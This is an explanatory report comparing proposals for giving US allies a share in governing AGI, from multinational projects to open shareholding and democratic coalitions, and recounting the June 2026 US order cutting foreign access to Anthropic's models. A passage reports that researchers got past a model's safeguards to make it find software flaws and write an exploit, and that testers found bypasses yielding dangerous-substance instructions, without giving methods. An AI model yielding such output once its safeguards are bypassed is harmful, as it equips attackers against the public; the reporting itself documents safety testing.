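Belfield compares his partnership with a project under private companies and one under a single government. He ranks the three from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven qualities.

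| Quality | Private companies | One government | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of racing between rivals | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

He presents these judgements as his own contribution to an unsettled debate. Companies do badly on safety because investors and competitors push them to release products quickly. A national project would be the most secure, but other countries might fear that the US would use AGI against them, and a president might misuse it at home. An allied project's members make nearly all advanced chips, so it would have a large lead and could spend more time on testing. Hiding a training run or preparing a surprise attack would also be harder, because several governments would have to agree to it.

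The last argument depends on the allies being able to restrain the United States, and the partnership gives them few ways to do so. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted partly by contribution, but he thinks each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the United States to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the allies. On the scale of rights, the allies would have access and consultation.

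The allies could also leave, though the effect would vary by country. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and Taiwan could threaten to withhold chips, while Britain and Canada would mostly be withdrawing researchers. Belfield suggests that the allies could threaten to start their own project, possibly built around a reported European Commission proposal to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. American companies now spend several times that amount each year. He accepts that the threat is not very credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence.

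Belfield contrasts his partnership with the Manhattan Project, which he says gave allies no part in decisions. But Britain had a right of consent from 1943, more than any ally would have under his plan. His partnership would be public, however, and legislatures in several countries would have to vote on its funding. Congress would know the terms from the beginning, so they would be harder to disown than Britain's.

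### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

The partnership is the last of four institutions in Belfield's paper. The first is national regulation of frontier AI. Another, an International AI Agency, would set safety standards, inspect data centres and help countries use AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members would sell advanced chips only to countries whose AI regulation the agency had certified.

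The three international bodies would support one another. A country might have to sign the chip agreement before it could join the partnership, and the agency could inspect the licensed companies that received the weights. China would be outside the partnership, because Belfield considers the risk of espionage too high. But the partnership could reassure China by notifying it of training runs, sharing edited test results, or even accepting inspections.

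As part of the chip agreement, Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys, which he compares to distributing a veto. His main aim is to make smuggled chips useless. But if the partnership's own clusters used such chips and each ally held a key, any ally could stop a training run before it began, which could help allies more than the partnership itself would. Washington would probably resist this for the same reason it would resist voting.

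### A single project for the whole world

An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), went much further than Belfield's or MacAskill's. It would give a single institution the exclusive right to develop advanced AI worldwide. Any country could join, and the United States and China might sponsor it together. Its highly secure facility would be in a neutral place such as Singapore. A follow-up paper, *Taking control* (2023), would also have the institution prevent anyone else from developing advanced AI illegally.

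All the signatories would share the benefits of MAGIC's work, beginning with scientific discoveries, but only vetted experts would take part in the most sensitive research. Everyone outside MAGIC would have to keep each training run below a limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. That is a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty and, by Belfield's figures, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The limit would fall as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

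MAGIC would treat allies and rivals alike, so an American ally would get no special position from its alliance, but it also would not have to depend on Washington's goodwill. The proposal leaves open whether governments would agree to the ban. Belfield's partnership avoids this problem by starting with one pilot project among countries that already cooperate.

### Open shareholding

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, wants to keep most of what exists. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, calls current practice an imperfect version of his model, which has five elements:

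- One or more companies develop AGI, and people and institutions all over the world own their shares.
- Legal, political and technical safeguards make it hard for a government to seize the companies.
- The companies strengthen their governance, for instance with boards that meet more often and have staff of their own.
- A government sets the rules for responsible development and may enter a partnership with the companies.
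- Countries add whatever international agreements they can reach.

Intelsat gave its members votes in proportion to their investment, but only governments and the telecoms bodies they chose could take part. Under Bostrom's model, a Japanese pension fund or a Danish teacher could buy shares. Foreign governments could too, up to perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. Even rivals such as China could invest, and Bostrom hopes that a stake in the leading project would make them slightly less eager to race against it.

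Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to argue that open shareholding would spread the gains. This measure of inequality is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. It is about 0.89 for world wealth, and Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. If the United States nationalised AGI and every American had an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population. Ownership of a nationalised project would therefore be more unequal than share ownership. Foreign governments would also tax their citizens' dividends and spend the money at home, which would spread the gains from open shareholding further.

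The comparison works better for money than for control, as Anthropic's listing shows.

### The leading companies go public

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83 each, which valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private sale.

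OpenAI may follow. It filed confidentially for a listing in June but had not chosen a date, and was valued at $852 billion at the time (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, was due to list the same week (Dina 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). Alphabet has been public for years.

Citizens of several allied countries could buy shares directly in Anthropic's listing. The investors' guide *Anthropic IPO* records public offerings in Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, Switzerland and parts of the European Economic Area. Forge Global, a marketplace for private-company shares, lists the Qatar Investment Authority, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX among the earlier investors, along with the Scottish fund manager Baillie Gifford. Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would not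 be founders of MacAskill's project or members of Belfield's partnership. The governments most interested in a share of control have so far been less active buyers than these three states.

Buying shares brings little control. Each ordinary share has one vote, but Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the voting power on general shareholder matters through a single special share (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). A separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). In the private sale, Google and Nvidia each paid about $10 billion for shares with no votes, so a foreign government could hardly expect better terms.

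Bostrom's own measure gives a different result when founders have special votes. If seven people held 50.1 per cent of the votes and the rest were spread as unevenly as share ownership in general, the Gini coefficient for votes would be between 0.95 and 0.96, almost the same as for his nationalised project. The income from the shares would still be more widely spread.

### What 2 per cent would buy

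An allied pension fund that wanted 2 per cent of Anthropic would pay about $30 billion at the listing price and need some 360 million shares, more than a third of those on sale at the listing. By comparison, MacAskill's plan would give each allied founder about 1.9 per cent of his proposed project for around $21 billion, along with a part in a collective veto.

The fund would probably get no income at first. Anthropic is likely to burn through billions of dollars in its first years on the market, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The fund could make money only by selling its shares for more than it paid.

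Suppose the company earns $100 billion a year before tax and pays out everything left after the 21 per cent American corporate tax. The table leaves out any tax on the dividends.

| Situation | The fund's yearly income | The fund's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Every share has one vote | $1.58 billion | 2 per cent |
| Founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes through a special share | $1.58 billion | About 1 per cent |
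| Founders own 1 per cent of the shares, with 1,000 votes each | $1.58 billion | 0.18 per cent |
| The United States raises the tax to 50 per cent | $1 billion | No change |
| The United States nationalises the company | None, apart from any compensation | None |

The third case uses numbers from Bostrom, who suggests three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. He would let anyone buy the first class but might limit the second to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If only the fund held ten-vote shares, it would have 1.8 per cent of the votes instead of 0.18 per cent. An allied government could therefore ask for shares with more votes as part of a wider agreement on AI.

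At a tax rate of 21 per cent, the US Treasury would collect $21 billion a year, 13 times as much as the fund would, without buying any shares. Bostrom acknowledges that other countries might prefer an organisation like Intelsat because it could keep their profits out of reach of American taxes. He also accepts that a tax close to 100 per cent would amount to confiscation, but he sets no limit below that.

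Nationalisation could hurt the fund even if Washington paid a fair market price. The fund would get its $30 billion back if the price had not changed, but it would lose the future profits from AGI, which were the reason to invest.

With 1 or 2 per cent of the votes, the fund could support or oppose directors and shareholder proposals, and it would have more influence if other allied investors voted the same way. Bostrom adds that shareholders in a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a public purpose, could sue if it neglected that purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. But shareholders do not decide which models the US government lets the company sell abroad. Owning shares would not have restored allies' access to leading models when Washington cut it off in June 2026.

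### Guarding against expropriation

Bostrom's main safeguard against a government seizing the company is shareholders' self-interest. If powerful people in many countries own shares, they have a reason to defend it. He also proposes treaties, public promises by American leaders, and overseas holding companies like those that oil and mining firms use when they invest in unstable countries.

American shareholders would resist a seizure of the whole company. But Washington could force only the foreign shareholders to sell, and American investors might be glad to buy those shares cheaply. Bostrom also wants a promise against such forced sales. An allied fund would depend on that promise much more than an American one would.

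The company could also keep some data centres and copies of the weights abroad, so that the United States could not seize everything at once. This has the same security drawback as MacAskill's allied data centres.

Another safeguard is a kill switch that no single country controls. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to stop sending messages to shut the data centres down. This is safer than MacAskill's version, which one leader could apparently use alone, but American engineers could still try to disable it.

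Courts also offer some protection. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled on 27 August 2026 that the Department of War's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. The case supports Bostrom's preference for established law over new institutions, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen with AGI, because the stakes would be much higher and Congress could change the law.

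### Wealth and the host government

The most obvious objection to open shareholding is that rich people and rich countries would own most of AGI. Bostrom calls this unfortunate but asks what the alternative would be. People in poor countries would have even less say over an American state project or a privately held company. Governments and charities could also buy shares on their behalf. The objection matters less for the allies, because most of them are wealthy and have large pension funds.

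Others object to the fortunes that founders and early investors would make from a technology that may endanger everyone. Bostrom replies that both groups invested under existing rules, and that governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily. Such a tax would also fall on allied shareholders unless it exempted them.

The harder problem for allies is that the host government can override the company's owners. Bostrom agrees that the United States could block a product, halt training or restrict exports, and he wants it to keep the power to stop unsafe systems. But he argues that the government would have at least as much power over a national project, whereas a company could refuse to cooperate. The company and the government could therefore each block the other's plans.

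The second veto would limit the American government, but it would belong to the company's directors. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the directors, and an allied government could not remove them no matter how many ordinary shares it bought. American rules on foreign ownership might also prevent it from buying a large stake.

Bostrom's model allows for a public-private partnership, so an ally could buy shares for the income and also join a partnership like Belfield's to be consulted. The ally would still have no vote on what the United States did with AGI.

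## A coalition of democracies without joint control

Belfield's partnership would train a model on its members' behalf. Other writers want a looser coalition, in which democracies coordinate their export controls, safety rules and data centres while American companies and agencies keep deciding how to build AGI. Such a coalition would require little of Washington, and Pax Silica is already a partial version of it.

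### From a wartime pact to an entente

The idea of a coalition of democracies started out closer to joint control. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would be involved in some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers.

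He also wanted a close alliance of democracies to develop superintelligence, and suggested the Quebec Agreement as a model. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would bring their part of the chip supply chain, and other NATO members would bring their industry. He thought the allies would provide "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence.

If he meant to copy the consent clause of the 1943 Quebec Agreement, his plan would go further than Belfield's by giving the allies a veto over use. But he proposes no voting rule, and he wants the largest computing clusters built in the United States and the core infrastructure under American control. He also wants Congress involved from the start, with Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, which would rule out a secret pact like the Quebec Agreement.

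The alliance would make a separate offer to other countries. If they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules, it would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to attack them with the technology. China would get its offer once it was clear that the United States would win. Aschenbrenner thought the size of the lead would matter greatly for safety, because the alliance could stop for six months to check that it could control its systems without falling behind if it were two years ahead, but not if it were only two months ahead.

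Most of these political predictions have not come true so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review of his forecasts, found no merger of the companies, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies, though some of his deadlines run to 2028.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar strategy later in 2024 and called it an "entente". A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain and scaling up quickly. He did not suggest that members would need each other's consent to use the technology.

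The physicist Max Tegmark criticized this strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if the United States raced China to AGI, "the only winners will be machines", so the race was against America's own interests. If he is right, allies would share the danger of the race but, unlike the United States, could not slow it down.

Anthropic wants democracies to have a large lead over China in AI. Its paper *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping Chinese developers from copying American models. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The allies' main role in this plan is to make chips and chipmaking machines and keep them from China. Anthropic has a commercial interest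 in these controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

### Amodei's six goals

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, describes the coalition in more detail. It has six working goals.

| Goal | What members would do |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | Share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries |
| Risks | Adopt compatible safety standards and work together against misuse, such as terrorists designing biological weapons |
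| Benefits | Spread AI's economic gains, for example by harmonising the approval of new medicines |
| Mutual defence | Produce enough cyberdefences, drones and classified computing power, and share intelligence |
| Repression | Reject AI-powered tyranny and adopt legal safeguards at home |
| Economic stability | Coordinate support for workers and economies if AI causes mass unemployment |

Amodei adds that each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". This would protect France and Japan from interference, but also the United States, where the leading AI companies are. None of the goals includes giving an ally a seat on a company's board or at an American regulator.

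Under his plans for regulation, for example, independent testers would examine every model above a certain size for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, and for Anthropic's models that would be the American government.

Suppose British testers found that a new American model could help someone design a dangerous virus. They could send their results to Washington, and American officials could easily check them because the two countries would have compatible standards. Britain could also ban the model at home. But if the American regulator approved the model's release, Britain could not stop the release, and a virus designed with the model's help could still reach Britain.

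The supply-chain goal would cost some allies a lot, since the Netherlands and Japan would have to give up sales of chipmaking machines to China. In return they would have free access to chips, but Amodei does not promise them access to American models. In the month he published his essay, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts. None of the six goals would clearly have prevented this.

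The coalition's goal of preventing repression could also bind the United States. Amodei's proposed safeguards include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to the government's bulk purchases of personal data. He presents these as changes to American law, so the United States would not yet meet the coalition's standards. He does not explain who would judge whether members meet them. If the allies could, they would gain some influence over American surveillance and policing, but none over the training of AGI.

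### The Hoover plan's small circle

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting a few allies see much more. The paper, written for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, examines what hostile governments or terrorists could do with the most advanced AI and what would happen if people lost control of a powerful model. It proposes that a small group of countries study these threats together and develop countermeasures. Two of its four authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, later commented on drafts of Amodei's essay.

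The group would grow out of the American and British AI safety institutes, which by 2024 had agreed to cooperate and started testing models from three leading companies before release. Besides testing commercial products, members would train models specifically to do harm, much as vaccine researchers handle dangerous viruses, to learn what an enemy might build and how to recognise it. Private companies would do most of the technical work, because the authors do not expect governments to match the companies' money or expertise.

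Zelikow and colleagues want a coalition of the "ready, willing, and able". They would not automatically admit Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States and Britain. They think choosing further members would be one of the coalition's hardest decisions.

On the scale of rights, a member of the small circle would have unusually deep access and would probably be consulted often. But the group would not regulate the industry, which the proposal treats as a national responsibility. The proposal also calls for governments to know enough about the best models to decide whether to take "extraordinary measures" to secure them as AI begins to improve itself. Britain could help judge whether an American model needed such measures, but only the United States could take them.

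Membership would not necessarily lead to a place in an AGI project, either. The proposal compares itself to a base camp and AGI to the summit, and it leaves open whether governments should pursue AGI at all.

Outside the small circle, they suggest a group of countries that supply AI hardware. The United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the supply chain outside China. The leading AI countries could share the benefits of safe AI with countries that agreed to regulate their own AI development, and enforce the deal by controlling hardware exports. They consider this worth exploring but do not endorse it. The authors would welcome China into a broader suppliers' group if it set up a safety institute. An even wider group would share scientific knowledge, as the panel led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio did in 2024 with 30 countries, including China.

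The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, recommends a similar structure in its *Memorandum for President Trump on Allies & Partners*. An inner group of the most capable and secure partners would develop critical technologies, and broader partnerships would build applications.

### The case against a closed club

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) welcomes Amodei's support for binding regulation but thinks Amodei's coalition is too narrow. A disease designed with AI would spread through member and non-member countries alike. Ryan argues that a closed coalition would struggle to verify what happened in the countries it excluded, and that those countries would have little reason to accept rules they had not helped write. He points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections covered rivals as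 well as allies.

Ryan also objects that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits. Many of them have weak hospitals and poor cyberdefences, so they are among the most exposed to AI's dangers. He proposes four steps:

- The UN General Assembly would start work on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.
- The countries most at risk would have a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting.
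- Arms-control experts would help design inspections that work even between rivals.
- A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

Unlike Amodei's coalition, the last step would take some decisions away from Washington. But a US ally would then be only one of many countries with a say in them, and the United States would be very unlikely to agree.

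Supporters of a coalition can reply that it could start sooner and then grow. Amodei would begin with like-minded democracies, admit any country that met the standards, and ideally end up with the whole world. Zelikow and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement, and that the global bodies for biological and chemical weapons have discouraging records. Talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. Ryan accepts that verification is hard but considers the difficulty a reason to begin early.

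Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty with China would hold, because if a lead of a few months could be decisive, each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do the same. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also assume that the United States and China distrust each other, but they want the two countries to lead a coalition that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, with verification as a key part. The disagreement depends largely on whether inspectors could find a secret training run in time. The size of the data centres would make a run easier to find, but training methods that need less computing power would make it harder.

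The supporters' reply is strong on speed but weaker on legitimacy, because countries that joined later would have to accept the founders' rules. America's allies in Intelsat also accepted weak terms at first, but they had votes and a promise to renegotiate, and Amodei's coalition offers neither. Ryan's complaint also applies to allies inside the coalition. The Dutch, for example, would have to enforce controls on chipmaking machines without a say in what American companies built with the chips.

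### Carnegie's data centre model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that allies could gain more influence by hosting data centres. To find out where companies have reason to build, they modelled the same hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. The model, explained in an appendix (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), adds up costs and revenues over 12 years, assumes new chips every four years, and discounts future amounts by about 6 per cent a year.

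The main finding is that speed matters most. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how much different problems would cost an American site over its lifetime.

| Problem | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure for the delay. The site is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. At 6 per cent a year, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $9.43 billion now, a loss of $570 million. The real loss to an AI company could be larger, because these figures don't include the advantage of training a better model before its competitors.

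Getting from approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the Emirates, excluding any delays from the war with Iran, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. In the model, the United States is the second most attractive location, after the Emirates, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. Allies could therefore attract data centres by approving them faster, without paying large subsidies.

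The ranking is less certain than the finding about speed, because the model assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue in every country. A 5 per cent rise in revenue would add 8.5 per cent to a data centre's value, which is more than the Emirates' 3.5 per cent advantage over the United States.

### What each side would gain

The United States is short of electricity for new data centres, and local opposition to them is growing even in states that used to welcome them, such as Virginia and Georgia. Allies could offer hydropower in Canada, solar power in Australia and cool sites in the north. Many foreign customers also need data centres nearby, because their countries' laws require certain data to stay there or because some services, such as self-driving cars, may need very quick responses. If Washington offers its partners nothing, they may make their own arrangements with China or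 with each other.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues list tax revenue, jobs, skilled researchers and more reliable access to computing power as benefits for the partners. They accept that allies have reason to worry about American reliability but consider American technology and capital indispensable. Brookings similarly judges that no group of middle powers could match American spending.

They also say that partners would secure a "seat at the AI governance table". But the coalition they describe is a loose network with no formal structure, so it is unclear how an ally would take part in governance. Their more concrete proposals aim to make cooperation easier. Members would speed up security reviews of each other's investments, recognise each other's safety tests and report incidents in the same way.

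One proposal would give allies some influence over US controls on advanced chips. The Biden administration drew up a rule that gave countries different levels of access to these chips, based partly on their security ties with the United States. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests a new version that Washington might negotiate with its allies instead of imposing on them. The allies could then bargain over who got chips and how well data centres had to protect them, but not over the models that companies trained on those chips.

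### What hosting gives an ally in practice

A host government can require the operator to work with local firms. Its armed forces can run AI within the country, which keeps their data from foreign parties. But a 100-megawatt site is now too small to train a frontier model, so it would mostly run models that companies trained elsewhere.

A host country can use faster approval as a bargaining chip. If Germany approved a 100-megawatt site a year faster, this would be worth about $550 million to the operator, on the American figures, and the government could ask for free use of some of the chips in return. If losing 5 per cent of revenue costs the operator about $850 million, Germany could take about 3 per cent of the site's capacity before the operator was worse off. With the site at full capacity, that share is worth about $6 million a month. This much computing would be useful for running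 public services, but far too little for Germany to develop its own frontier model.

Germany would also need a model to run on the chips. It could use one whose weights anyone can download. But it would need the developer's permission to use the best American models, and Washington could forbid the developer to give that permission.

Some governments are giving away part of what they could gain. India offers foreign data centre operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could be worth more than $500 million to a single 100-megawatt site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think faster approval would probably be cheaper, and they warn against giving up tax revenue for decades when AI may change the economy so much.

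They expect hosts to have a substantial say over safety tests and even over the values that developers build into AI. This seems too optimistic for most allies. A host can set conditions for data centres on its territory, but a developer that dislikes them can train its next model elsewhere, such as in Texas. They themselves say that the countries with the leading developers have the first claim on setting the rules.

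### Pax Silica

According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, the Trump administration's Pax Silica initiative follows several earlier American efforts, including the Biden administration's Minerals Security Partnership of 2022. American supply-chain policy now extends from mining to chip factories, data centres and technical standards. The Trump administration plans to create an investment consortium to support Pax Silica.

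Pax Silica resembles only the first of Amodei's six goals. An ally that joins can hope for investment and a more secure supply of materials and chips, but it gets no say in how American companies train or release their models.

Pax Silica is also open to countries that are not democracies. Israel and Qatar, a monarchy, joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates this as a diplomatic achievement. Amodei, however, would have coalition members reject AI-powered repression.

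Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry that the administration will focus on the Gulf when helping companies build data centres abroad. They want the United States to work with the Gulf states but not depend on them, because their governments have close ties to China and want to use AI for surveillance. Data centres in the region are also at risk of attack. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

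The Gulf states compete with democratic allies to be Washington's partners, and they have plenty of money and energy and few planning disputes. If Washington chooses partners by what they can supply, Germany's NATO membership may matter less than how long it takes to open a data centre there, which is 42 months.

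## The 2026 cut-off of allied access to American models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of allies such as Britain and Japan, from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Some American organisations regained access to one of them in late June, and the other returned worldwide on 1 July. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. It reportedly dropped that request in October.

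### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable blocks most requests related to hacking, and anyone could use it. Mythos has fewer safeguards and can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it only to chosen organisations for defensive work, through Project Glasswing. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries, including health, power and water providers, had used a Mythos model to check their systems, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

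Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. American officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Amodei resisted. A White House official later called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", as Bracy recounts in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

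Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Because it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, Anthropic shut both models down but left its older models running.

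The Commerce Department's letter technically required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access. The department often sends chip companies private letters about particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review ordinary licence applications, but the Commerce Department did not need their approval for the letter, as S&P Global (2026) reported from a congressional hearing. The State Department, which handles relations with allies, therefore had no formal part in the decision.

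Allies had access to the models but no other rights, so Washington did not have to warn them before cutting it off. Britain was the best-placed ally because AISI had tested both models before their release. But when members of the House of Lords asked about the order on 16 June, the minister could tell them only that the government was "in touch" with Washington, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the order, an allied scientist on secondment to Anthropic would also have lost access to the model.

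The immediate harm was probably small, because Fable had been public for only three days and few hospitals or companies abroad could have come to depend on it. Allied governments were more worried about what would happen if Washington cut off access to a model they had used for years.

### The American case for acting

American officials had a serious reason to worry, because Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos and Anthropic had released it to a public of hundreds of millions. If its safeguards failed, criminals and hostile states would have an exceptional hacking tool. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) mentions concerns about misuse by Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own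 assessment of the risk. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

The American view also had some support in Britain. One member of the Lords said AISI had found ways past the safeguards before the launch, including some that could produce instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister did not dispute this. Another member said Washington had acted urgently on a security flaw, with no hidden agenda.

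The evidence for this particular danger looks weak in hindsight. Anthropic found that less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders could check it by running the other models. Almost 80 security experts signed an open letter arguing that the order took good tools away from defenders without a real risk to justify it. Anthropic also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

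A pause of a few days was still reasonable on 12 June, when officials had a report of a bypass and the company would not withdraw the model. But the rule they chose was a poor match for the danger, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass and the order applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian spy.

City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials wanted to force Anthropic to withdraw the models completely, and that a ban on foreign users was the means they had available. They had not set out to target Britain or Europe. If so, the allies lost access because of a dispute between Washington and an American company.

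### Britain's request and the Evian summit

The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, spent the following weekend trying to get an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Officials expected any relaxation to apply to every country, not just Britain. The report of a refusal comes from one anonymous source, but Britain never got its exemption.

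Other allies were more cautious. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody's done anything wrong" but that countries should learn from the episode and diversify (Bloomberg Law, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). The European Commission accepted that powerful models might justify security measures but argued that the measures should not discriminate against trusted partners (Euronews, 2026).

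The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries raised the idea of a trusted partners scheme with Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary. It would let vetted countries or companies use restricted American models, which the allies argued would strengthen their cyberdefences against China. Lutnick had signed the order and was joining talks with Anthropic remotely from the summit.

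Two days later the leaders had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest that Europeans could "safely use the best AI models", according to The National (2026). Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, hoped for "intensive co-ordination with the American government". Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, said afterwards that the leaders had not addressed the suspension "head-on".

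The summit's results concerned standards more than access. The leaders agreed to share data and adopt common methods for assessing AI models, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). President Macron of France announced a platform on which democracies would define standards for frontier developers, and the G7 planned a ministers' meeting in September to shape it. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted an international forum on testing. Mensch was wary because American companies might write the standards at home and then export them.

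The exemption for Britain and the trusted partners scheme were both requests for access. Merz's proposal for co-ordination and Macron's for a platform came closer to a right to be consulted, but the platform would cover how companies test their models, not what the US government lets them export.

None of these requests was for advance notice of the next order, although even a day's notice would have helped in June. AISI could have sent Washington its own findings on Fable's safeguards, and foreign users could have switched to another model. Washington might still have issued the order, but it would have had better evidence about the risk.

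### How access returned

American organisations got access back first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On the same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first.

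Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, which removed the licence requirement for exports and for "deemed exports", the American legal term for giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology. Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore use the models again.

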